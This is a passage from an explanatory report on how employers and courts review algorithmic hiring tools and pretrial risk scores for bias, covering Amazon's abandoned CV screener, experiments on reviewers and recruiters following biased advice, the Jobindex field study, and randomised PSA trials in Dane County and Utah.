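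Someone, such as the chief executive, will usually be able to overrule the reviewers, and should have to give written reasons for doing so. The record should also include the counts for each group, the cut-off, any objections and the exact version of the model. The version matters because approving one version gives little assurance about a later one. Canadian departments must complete a new impact assessment after significant modifications, under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

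### Amazon's CV tool

Amazon's abandoned CV tool shows how little outsiders can learn when a company keeps its review private. Most of what the public knows comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to these people, Amazon began the work in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs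 more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the particular terms it had found as neutral, but this could not rule out other forms of discrimination. A more basic fault was that the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Dastin's sources gave bias as one of two reasons Amazon scrapped the tool, though retellings often mention only the bias. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether bias alone would have ended the project. The article does not explain what test revealed the bias or how large the gap was. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is not known whether any woman missed out on a job because of them.

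Any rule that applies only at launch does not cover the testing period. Canada's directive, for example, excludes systems in test environments. If recruiters see the results of a tool that is officially still on trial, those results may influence hiring before anyone has reviewed the tool. An employer can avoid this by hiding the results from recruiters until the review is over.

### Can reviewers see bias when it is in front of them?

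Most reviews assume that a competent person who sees the group results will understand them. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers recruited online. The participants used FairAware, a dashboard the researchers had designed with HR specialists. It showed results for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers.

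The 10,000 job seekers in the data were invented, so the researchers could plant disadvantages and know the right answers. They gave women and people aged 54 or over two fewer skills on average, for example. For each group, the dashboard showed the impact ratio and three other measures:

- the difference between the group's rate of suggestions and the average rate
- how often similar candidates got the same result
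- how often a result would change if a characteristic such as sex were different

It also combined the four into an overall fairness score, using weights that the user could adjust.

Each participant chose a characteristic, such as age, and named the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Only four of the 14 wrong answers named the wrong group, and most of the others were too vague to score. The task was easy because the dashboard's home page displayed the three worst-scoring groups and users could look up the scores for any characteristic. Participants who spent longer on it did better, but those who understood the measures better did not, apparently because participants could find the worst number without knowing what it meant.

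Many participants did not understand the impact ratio. After using the dashboard, all 70 answered a multiple-choice question about a ratio of 0.75. The right answer was that the disadvantaged group gets suggestions at 75% of the privileged group's rate, for instance 7.5% of women against 10% of men. One wrong option was a 75% chance of a suggestion, regardless of what happens to the other group. Only 43 participants chose correctly, and 16 of them scored nothing when they had to explain the measure in their own words. The measure is easy to get backwards. At one point Verheyden and colleagues imply that a high ratio is a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a low ratio is.

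The median score on the full comprehension test was 40% before the tasks and 43% after them. HR employees did no better than job seekers. People already familiar with fairness measures felt more confident, but familiarity had little connection with how much they understood. An employer that chooses reviewers for their confidence with these measures could therefore end up with people who understand them poorly.

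The participants were paid £9 an hour and spent about 17 minutes on the tasks, and nothing depended on their answers. Reviewers with a month and a statistician to consult should do better, but their job would be harder because, unlike the participants, they would have to decide whether a gap was serious enough to stop a launch. Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short comprehension questions into such dashboards. A simpler precaution is to give reviewers the counts as well as the ratio, because "The tool advanced 57 of 300 women and 75 of 300 men" is harder to misread than "0.76".

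The layout of the evidence can also influence what reviewers look for. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment with 16 people who built machine-learning models at a technology company. They played a consultant checking two models that rated employees' performance, and marked any results they wanted to investigate further. For one model, they saw every result, with 12 statistically significant gaps highlighted. For the other, they saw a list of 12 such gaps and could click a group's name to see the rest.

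The participants marked about seven or eight flagged gaps in both versions. They marked an average of 2.25 unflagged results when everything was on the screen, but only 0.56 when they had to click to see them, even though the researchers had reminded them that they could. Some of these results seemed well worth checking. One participant worried about wrongly rating employees as poor performers, which does more harm than other errors. Another noticed low accuracy for a group that barely appeared in the training data.

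The experiment had a small sample of 16 people, and Law and colleagues did not establish whether the unflagged results were real biases. Still, it gives employers a reason to distrust a vendor's summary that lists only failures.

### Whether explanations reveal proxies

Vendors often supply explanations alongside the group results, usually a list of the features that most raised or lowered a score. A reviewer who saw on such a list that Amazon's tool lowered a score for the word "women's" would have understood the problem at once. "Executed" and "captured" would have been much harder to catch, because they look like ordinary signs of a productive engineer.

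In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues found that explanations helped people notice when a model relied directly on a protected characteristic, but not when it relied on a proxy. Explanations also tended to make people agree with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the bias, and about the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic, helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions.

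FairAware included a diagram showing how strongly characteristics such as sex, employment gaps and work experience were related to one another and to a candidate's score. Verheyden and colleagues asked 70 participants which other characteristics might have influenced the bias they had found. Only ten used the diagram to answer. Seven called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for this task, and two of the other five could not interpret it correctly.

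Reviewers would probably do better with a simple table showing how common each influential feature is in each group. If "executed" appears on 30% of men's CVs and 12% of women's, a reviewer can ask whether the word is relevant to the job. The employer still needs group data to make that table, so an explanation cannot replace the measurements. A language model's own account of its reasons cannot replace them either, as the tests of Claude 4 Sonnet showed.

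### What applicants and defendants can add

A table of rates covers only what someone thought to measure. A defendant might point out that they missed a hearing because the court sent the notice to an old address. A deaf applicant might explain why a timed listening game tests her hearing aids more than her memory, and an experienced recruiter might know that good call-centre staff often have patchy CVs.

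There is little direct evidence on how well such people review hiring or court tools, but an experiment with search results offers a comparison. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with 21 people, most of them students or university staff. Participants examined a search engine for Wikipedia articles and discussed whom its rankings might harm.

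For the search "famous doctor", the more advanced of two ranking models got a perfect score on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first. The participants noticed that most of the doctors were European men, which does not affect the score. They also asked where the articles came from and how the software defined fame. A hiring tool could likewise put qualified people at the top, nearly all of them from one group.

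The organisers had just shown the participants a search for "chemist" whose results also lacked women and ethnic minorities, which gave them some help. A statistician with data on the doctors' sex and nationality could also have measured the imbalance. The workshop's advantage was that participants raised the issue without anyone having decided in advance to measure it.

The last exercise went worse. Rezk and colleagues had secretly added words to the entry for a woman named Helen Keaney, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. Participants accepted the ranking as genuine and became suspicious only after the organisers had repeatedly prompted them to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the model's earlier good results had made participants trust it, even though they were there to look for faults. They could not confirm this because they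 had no comparison group that hadn't seen those results. The researchers had also chosen the searches themselves, and some participants may have known little about the subjects.

An employer should let applicants and recruiters bring their own cases instead of watching a demonstration, and include a few deliberate errors to see whether they notice. It should also keep measuring outcomes, because nobody can judge them from a single case. Consultation may still achieve nothing if nobody can act on the complaints. One workshop participant compared filtering search results at the end to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

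### How reviews fail

The organisation under review usually pays the reviewer. Canada treats payment as a possible conflict of interest, which reviewers must disclose, and recommends paying the reviewer's institution instead where possible. But its 2023 directive lets a department use a contracted vendor as its only expert at Levels II and III. A department can also skip the experts if it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The journal's referees would judge whether the article deserved publication, not whether the government should use the system. Payment also influences who gets chosen. Rezk and colleagues warn that where rules are ambiguous, companies have an incentive to pick auditors whose benchmarks suit them. An employer could reduce the problem by paying for the review but letting its staff representatives choose the reviewer.

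Even an independent reviewer may have no power to stop a launch. In Canada, the reviewer's report goes to the official who runs the programme and presumably wants it to go ahead. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that, before launch, this official approve a summary of how the system is fair and meets the directive's requirements, and send it to the Secretariat. That would make a named person answerable for the summary's claims, but they would still come from the official who runs the programme.

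A pass can also mean little because, as in New York, auditors can announce one without a standard for what counts as failing. Canada's questionnaire sorts projects by risk, but neither it nor the guide for reviewers limits how large the gap between groups can be. Two experts could both follow the instructions and still disagree about whether an impact ratio of 0.76 is a major or minor issue.

The most expensive failure is a review that comes too late. Canada wants reviewers to examine the finished system just before it goes live, which is sensible because a review of a prototype may not apply to the product. But by then the department has paid for the system and perhaps trained its staff, so rejecting it means admitting that money was wasted. Evidence can arrive even later, as when the audit of the Dutch CV sorter found faults in a product already in use.

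A buyer can protect itself in the contract. Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. A private employer has to negotiate those rights before it signs, and should make the purchase conditional on a trial with its own past applications. If it signs first and the vendor refuses to share any results by group, the reviewers can examine only the vendor's claims.

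## Recruiters reviewing a tool's recommendations

Recruiters decide which of a hiring tool's recommendations to follow, and many employers count on them to catch the unfair ones. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of hiring tools. EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that simply adding a person to an automated process does not guarantee better outcomes, often because that person has too little control over the system.

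### What a reviewer has to detect

Like an airport officer checking X-ray images for weapons, a recruiter checking recommendations for unfairness sees mostly harmless cases and often has unclear evidence. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell unfair recommendations from acceptable ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error given the same evidence).

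Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are unfair. A reviewer catches 60% of the unfair ones and wrongly overrides 10% of the fair ones.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unfair recommendations | 30 | 20 |
| 950 acceptable recommendations | 95 | 855 |

The reviewer misses 20 unfair recommendations and makes 125 overrides, 95 of them unnecessary. The reviewer is right in 88.5% of cases, but someone who accepted every recommendation would be right in 95% while catching none of the unfair ones. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer.

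A better measure of sensitivity, called $d'$, compares the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{share of unfair cases overridden}) - z(\text{share of acceptable cases overridden})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this reviewer, $d'$ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Reviewers with the same sensitivity can produce very different results if some override the tool more readily than others.

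| Reviewer | Unfair cases caught, of 50 | Needless overrides, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 30 | 95 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to override | 40 | 232 |
| Same sensitivity, slower to override | 20 | 35 |
| Higher sensitivity ($d'$ = 2.5), same rate of needless overrides | 44 | 95 |
| Overrides one case in eight at random | 6 | 119 |

If an employer tells recruiters to be more critical, they may catch ten more unfair cases but also make 137 more needless overrides. To catch more unfair cases without adding needless overrides, the employer has to make those cases easier to recognise.

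Needless overrides can also add bias. Suppose the 50 unfair cases are all women whom the tool wrongly rejected, and the reviewer reinstates 30 of them. If the 95 needless overrides remove 75 women and 20 men whom the tool had rightly advanced, the final list has 45 fewer women and 20 fewer men than the tool recommended.

All these figures depend on a definition of "unfair", and Langer and colleagues stress that reviewers need a standard of fairness before they can detect unfairness. Imagine a tool that marks down every applicant with a two-year gap in employment, regardless of sex. A reviewer who asks whether the score would change with the applicant's sex will find nothing wrong, but one who asks whether the gap matters for the job may override the recommendation. Unless the employer chooses between these standards, the two reviewers will disagree even if both read carefully.

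Reviewers' response bias can depend on whether a tool's score is too high or too low, as an experiment on marking schoolwork shows. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm.

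When the suggested mark was too low, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion and 1.6 if they thought an algorithm had. Goulas and colleagues used a regression to estimate the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too high, its supposed source made no reliable difference. The teachers needed only simple arithmetic to detect the error, so those who left harsh marks in place were probably deferring to the algorithm. Recruiters may be similarly slow to question a harsh score for an applicant, though nobody has repeated this experiment in hiring.

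### Workload, information and authority

Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. If the employer allows half that time, the reviewer might examine 500 cases properly and accept the rest unread. The reviewer would catch 15 unfair recommendations and miss 35. Needless overrides would also fall by half, to about 48, so a manager who looked only at the number of overrides might conclude that the tool had improved.

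Reviewers also need to see applicants the tool rejected, because reading the shortlist more carefully cannot help people who were unfairly left off it. Suppose a CV ranker advances 200 of 1,000 applicants and recruiters read only those 200. If the tool makes 50 unfair recommendations and 40 of them are rejections, only 10 are on the shortlist. A recruiter who catches 60% of those 10 will find six and miss the other 44 unfair recommendations.

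Even a reviewer who spots an error may be unable to correct it. If a reviewer makes 30 correct overrides, but a hiring manager must approve each one and rejects half, only 15 take effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, while creating the illusion that someone is in control.

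### People who followed a biased tool

Recruiters who are prone to automation bias may pass on a tool's discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people would follow racially biased advice. They recruited 575 people online in the US, asked each to draw up four shortlists, and obtained usable data from 528. For each shortlist, people had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any shortlist that included the unqualified candidate, and some others because of an error in the simulated advice, which left 1,526.

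All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student or cultural organisations indicated their race. ChatGPT wrote their work histories, and Wilson and colleagues used ratings from another 40 people to pick qualified candidates of similar quality. Each shortlist had three places for four similar candidates, so people had to favour one group. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with more White than non-White candidates.

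| Simulated advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Recommends one candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with balanced advice, people showed no significant preference for either group. When the tool recommended only one group for a high-paid job, about 90% of shortlists favoured that group. When the tool was moderately biased in either direction, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. The moderate bias towards White candidates copied preferences that Wilson and colleagues had measured in three language models.

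The tool's bias sometimes influenced even people who said its recommendations were unimportant. Severe bias that fitted racial stereotypes, recommending White candidates for high-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, changed their choices by only 4% on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. People may guard only against the discrimination they expect. Several recent language models favour Black candidates or women in altered-case tests, so a recruiter who watches only for bias against these groups could miss a tool's bias in their favour.

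Wilson and colleagues also had people take an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure how closely they associated race with social status. Some took it before drawing up the shortlists and others afterwards. Taking it first appeared to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black and Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs, by about 13%. But none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant, and people's scores on the test did not predict their choices. The result justifies another experiment but is too weak to justify buying the test as training.

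The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation because the qualified candidates were about equally good. People who followed the tool did not end up with worse candidates, and no single CV could show them that the advice was unfair. They could detect the bias only by noticing whom the tool had recommended. The experiment is good evidence that a tool can sway choices between similar applicants, which recruiters make all the time. It does not show that nine in ten recruiters would follow advice to reject someone who was clearly better. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters.

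### Professionals who often ignored the tool

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did test professionals, who followed the advice much less. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received money from a lender and decided how much to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would be a productive worker or a trustworthy borrower.

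In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals from the same countries chose one of these people from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed. About a third worked without a tool. Another third had a "generic" tool that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" tool that didn't use gender or nationality. The researchers told the professionals which kind of tool they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

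Even when the tool clearly recommended one candidate, the professionals chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic tool, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Without a tool, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair tool removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap, while the generic tool led them to favour men instead of women.

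A tool that consistently favors one group can skew selection even if recruiters follow it only 55% of the time, slightly more than the roughly 50% agreement expected if they ignored it. Suppose the tool always prefers the man in a mixed pair, and recruiters choose him in 55 pairs out of 100. They then select 45 women for every 55 men, an impact ratio of 0.82, which is only just above the four-fifths threshold.

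Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even so, the professionals passed on some of the generic tool's bias and added their own. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer candidates of their own nationality, and the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much with a tool as without one. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, although overseers probably have others. A recruiter who guards against automation bias could still override a fair recommendation to favour a compatriot.

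In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they were reluctant to challenge the employer's guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

The experiment's weakness is its task, since adding numbers for five minutes is very different from doing a job. The "fair" tool was also fair only in a narrow sense. It still used income, which can be a proxy for gender or nationality, and age, even though EU law forbids employers to discriminate by age. But the researchers assigned the tools at random, so the differences between the groups are good evidence of how each tool affected people's choices.

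### Recruiters at work in Denmark

Kaya and Bogers studied real recruitment at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. Its recruiters find candidates for employers by searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by software, which they can check or skip. The study covered 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. The recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates for these jobs, or 23 per job on average.

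Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. To estimate what would happen without review, they assumed that for each job Jobindex contacted the same number of candidates as the recruiter had, but took them from the top of the software's list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone, top of its list | 0.70 |
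| Recruiters alone, after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Of these, contacts from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, contacts from later searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together did better than either alone. This is a hopeful result, but recruiters chose when to check the list. They checked it for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695, often depending on how difficult a job seemed and which industry it was in. The two groups of jobs may therefore have differed in ways that affected the ratio. The software's own top picks had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.70 across all jobs, which is a slight sign of such a difference. Part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 could come from the jobs rather than the review.

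A comparison within the checked jobs avoids this problem. For those jobs, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.71, while the candidates recruiters chose from its list had a ratio of 0.79. Because both figures come from the same software and vacancies, they are better evidence that the recruiters corrected part of the imbalance. However, the contacts they made from the list were still less balanced than those of recruiters who had skipped it.

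The high ratio for later searches is harder to explain. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the list influenced how recruiters searched afterwards, but they could not determine how. Another possible explanation is that the list contains many of the best-matched men, so recruiters who have already contacted them find relatively more women among the remaining candidates. The figures also imply that only about a quarter of the contacts came from the list, so the combined ratio mostly measures recruiters' own searches rather than their review of the software's recommendations.

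Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from recruiters. It stopped showing names and photos in search results in 2021. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned some of its bias from recruiters' earlier decisions. The recruiters' choices became more balanced as they looked more closely. When they worked without the list, the ratio was 0.69 both among the candidates they saw in search results and among those whose CVs they opened, and 0.81 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more deliberation leads to fairer choices. But the study did not compare qualifications, so it could also mean that the women in the results were better qualified on average than the men.

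The ratio varied widely between occupations. It was 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management, where men had 75%. Men were over-represented among the contacts in about 85% of the 87 job categories. The overall ratio compares women and men across the whole database, including people who would never suit a given vacancy. If Jobindex handles more vacancies in construction than in nursing, the ratio will fall below 1 even when recruiters treat every applicant fairly.

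Balanced contact lists did not reduce candidates' interest. About 15% of the people contacted responded positively, and this share was very slightly higher for jobs with higher ratios. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired, so the study cannot show whether the better balance lasted through the rest of the hiring process.

### Why the results differ

In the two experiments, biased advice shifted people's choices towards the tool's favourites, while recruiters at Jobindex moved away from their tool's favourites. This is probably partly because people faced different choices in each setting. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to favour one group, even if they thought all four candidates deserved an interview, and the tool's advice gave them an easy way to break the tie. Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals also had to reject someone from every pair, but the candidates differed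 in education, age, income and interview score, so the professionals had reasons to disagree with the tool. A Jobindex recruiter could contact both candidates if both were good, or ignore the list and search for others.

The reviewers also saw different information about the candidates. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw each candidate's nationality, and many acted on their own preferences. Jobindex's recruiters could not do so as easily because gender was hidden. But hiding gender also makes it harder to notice that a list consists mostly of men, so they probably did not improve the gender balance by counting women. They may have valued experience that the software underrated, and may also have picked up clues to gender elsewhere in the CVs.

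Time pressure is another likely cause. Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes for five CVs, less than a minute each, because real recruiters often read that quickly. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test the idea by comparing workload with the ratio.

Experience does not necessarily stop recruiters from relying too much on a tool. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality tool but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better tool. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". At Jobindex, differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the gender ratio, so replacing a few careless recruiters would have changed little. The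 differences may have been small because the recruiters all use the same search engine.

No study has varied all these conditions one at a time with real recruiters. An employer therefore cannot assume its own reviewers will behave like Jobindex's, particularly if they see applicants' names and must fill a fixed number of places quickly.

### Designing the review

The evidence best supports correcting the tool before relying on people to catch its errors. Both experiments randomly assigned the advice people received, and less biased advice led to less biased choices, at least by race in the American study and by gender in the European one. The nationality gap that remained in Italy and Germany shows that employers also have to check how their recruiters use a fair tool.

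The Jobindex study gives some support for letting recruiters search beyond the tool's list, but that evidence comes from jobs the recruiters picked themselves. Hiding names and photos is also reasonable, but Jobindex hid them throughout the study, so the results cannot show how much difference that made.

Employers often rely on warnings and reminders. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested these with 93 people in Austria, nearly all of them students. Participants used a hiring dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two unqualified applicants and underrated a good one because it had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

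Some participants received basic instructions, some also read a warning that such systems make errors, and some read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. For the first job, people who read the warning opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 for those with basic instructions. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking.

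Neither message improved the selections. All three groups chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. People who checked more tended to choose better, but that may be because more conscientious people do both. People who had read the warning rated their decisions more highly than those with basic instructions did, so a warning could make recruiters more confident without making them more accurate. Kupfer and colleagues also compared a single overall score with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, and found no difference in the quality of the selections.

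Researchers have proposed several other measures, but the evidence for them in hiring is indirect or missing:

- **Judging before seeing the score.** Kupfer and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw an automated ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions than people who began with the candidates' information. Satisfaction is not accuracy, so this remains a plausible idea.
- **Adding a second reviewer.** This sounds safer, but in flight simulations that Kupfer and colleagues describe, crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.
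- **Setting rules for overrides and checking them for bias.** Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both. An employer could require a written reason for each override and compare how often recruiters overrule the tool for and against each group.
- **Telling recruiters how their choices turned out.** The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews asked for this. It would help only with applicants whom the employer hired.
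- **Planting errors.** Kupfer and colleagues suggest building deliberate mistakes into a tool and pointing out the ones that users miss. In experiments on industrial process control, people who had experienced failures in training relied less on the system afterwards.

Planted errors would also let an employer measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove because nobody may know what the right decision was. An employer that invents an applicant and deliberately misranks them knows the right decision in advance. If a team of reviewers caught 30 of 50 such errors, the catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The employer would also need to include correctly ranked invented applicants, to tell whether reviewers were better at spotting errors or just more willing to override the tool. It would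 have to plant some of the errors among the rejections, and remove all the invented applicants before they took a real person's place.

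## Judges and court officers overriding risk scores

A pretrial officer fills in the risk tool's form, sometimes after interviewing the defendant in jail, and a second set of rules turns the resulting score into a recommendation. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), these rules are called a decision-making framework. Each county writes its own, so the same score can lead to a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in another. Some officers add their own recommendation. The judge then decides, usually quickly and with little information, since a single court session can include dozens of these decisions (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021, *The Intuitive-Override Model*).

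A judge overrides the tool by deciding against its recommendation. A harsh override imposes bail or detention on someone the tool recommended for release, and a lenient override does the opposite. Most of the studies below count any mismatch between the recommendation and the decision as an override, even if the judge never looked at the score.

### Separating the tool's disparity from the judge's

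A racial gap in detention can come from the tool's recommendations, from judges and court officers overriding them, or from both.

| | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Judges release them anyway | −30 | −60 | +30 |
| Judges detain people recommended for release | +140 | +80 | +60 |
| Detained | 410 | 220 | 190 |

Judges detain 41% of the first group and 22% of the second, a gap of 19 percentage points. The tool's recommendations account for 10 of those points. Lenient overrides add 3, because judges give fewer of them to the first group, and harsh overrides add 6. An audit of the tool alone would miss the 9 points from overrides, almost half the gap.

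Equal detention rates can also hide a problem. If judges released 120 of the first group's 300 and 20 of the second group's 200, and made no harsh overrides, they would detain 180 people in each group. They might be correcting a tool that overstates the first group's risk, or they might be favouring that group. A court cannot tell which from the counts alone, so it also needs to know what the released people did afterwards.

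### A randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judicial officers who hold first hearings saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. They could give the defendant a signature bond, which costs nothing, or require cash bail.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that judges who saw the PSA moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But the trial found no significant difference in new criminal activity (28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it), missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

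Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, examined the decisions more closely, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Their counts give these percentages:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge required it when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
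| Judge required it when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changed who had to pay bail more than it changed how many people had to. Judges who saw it still rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

It is hard to tell whether the PSA made these decisions more accurate, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved under a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 cases. Without the score, judges give signature bonds to 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who do not. With the score, those numbers are 605 and 135. Because cases were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble under a signature bond. If five more of them received one, five fewer faced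 needless cash bail. The score therefore prevented five needless demands for bail and 15 mistaken releases, even though the total number of errors remains unknown.

In the real data, neither kind of error changed significantly, overall or for white or non-white arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had always followed the tool's recommendations, it would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did, particularly on non-white arrestees. The judges' lenient overrides therefore probably spared many people needless cash bail, especially non-white people. These estimates come from interim data, which the researchers present mainly to illustrate their method.

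The tool recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, although only 18% missed a hearing, 25% had new criminal activity and 5% had new violent criminal activity. This harshness may come from the county's framework rather than the PSA's scores. If so, Dane County could have fixed it by raising the score at which the framework recommends cash bail.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why the PSA did not change defendants' behavior. First, the scores separated people poorly. Defendants with high scores for missing hearings missed them only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under cash bail. If the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the judge decided, even a perfect score could not have reduced misconduct much, though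 an override that imposed cash bail would still burden the defendant financially.

### Harsher judges in Utah

A second trial of the PSA found the opposite pattern of disagreement. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision without a hearing. The judges read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement, may search the defendant's record, and see the PSA in the half of cases assigned to receive it.

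The PSA recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. Seeing the score made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still required cash bail in 72% of those cases, compared with 80% for judges who did not see it. Following the tool more closely would have meant more cash bail in Dane County but much less in Utah, so a court cannot assume that overrides will have the same effect as they did elsewhere, even if it uses the same tool.

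In Utah, some judges had not seen the PSA's recommendations. Among the people it recommended they release, police rearrested 14.0% of those given cash bail and 9.8% of those released without it, over two years. The rate was higher with bail even though people who cannot pay spend time in jail, where they have less opportunity to be arrested again. The judges may have noticed a real warning sign in the officer's statement. Bail may also have done harm, for example by keeping people in jail long enough to lose their jobs. Either way, 86% of the people given cash bail against the tool's advice were not rearrested in those two years.

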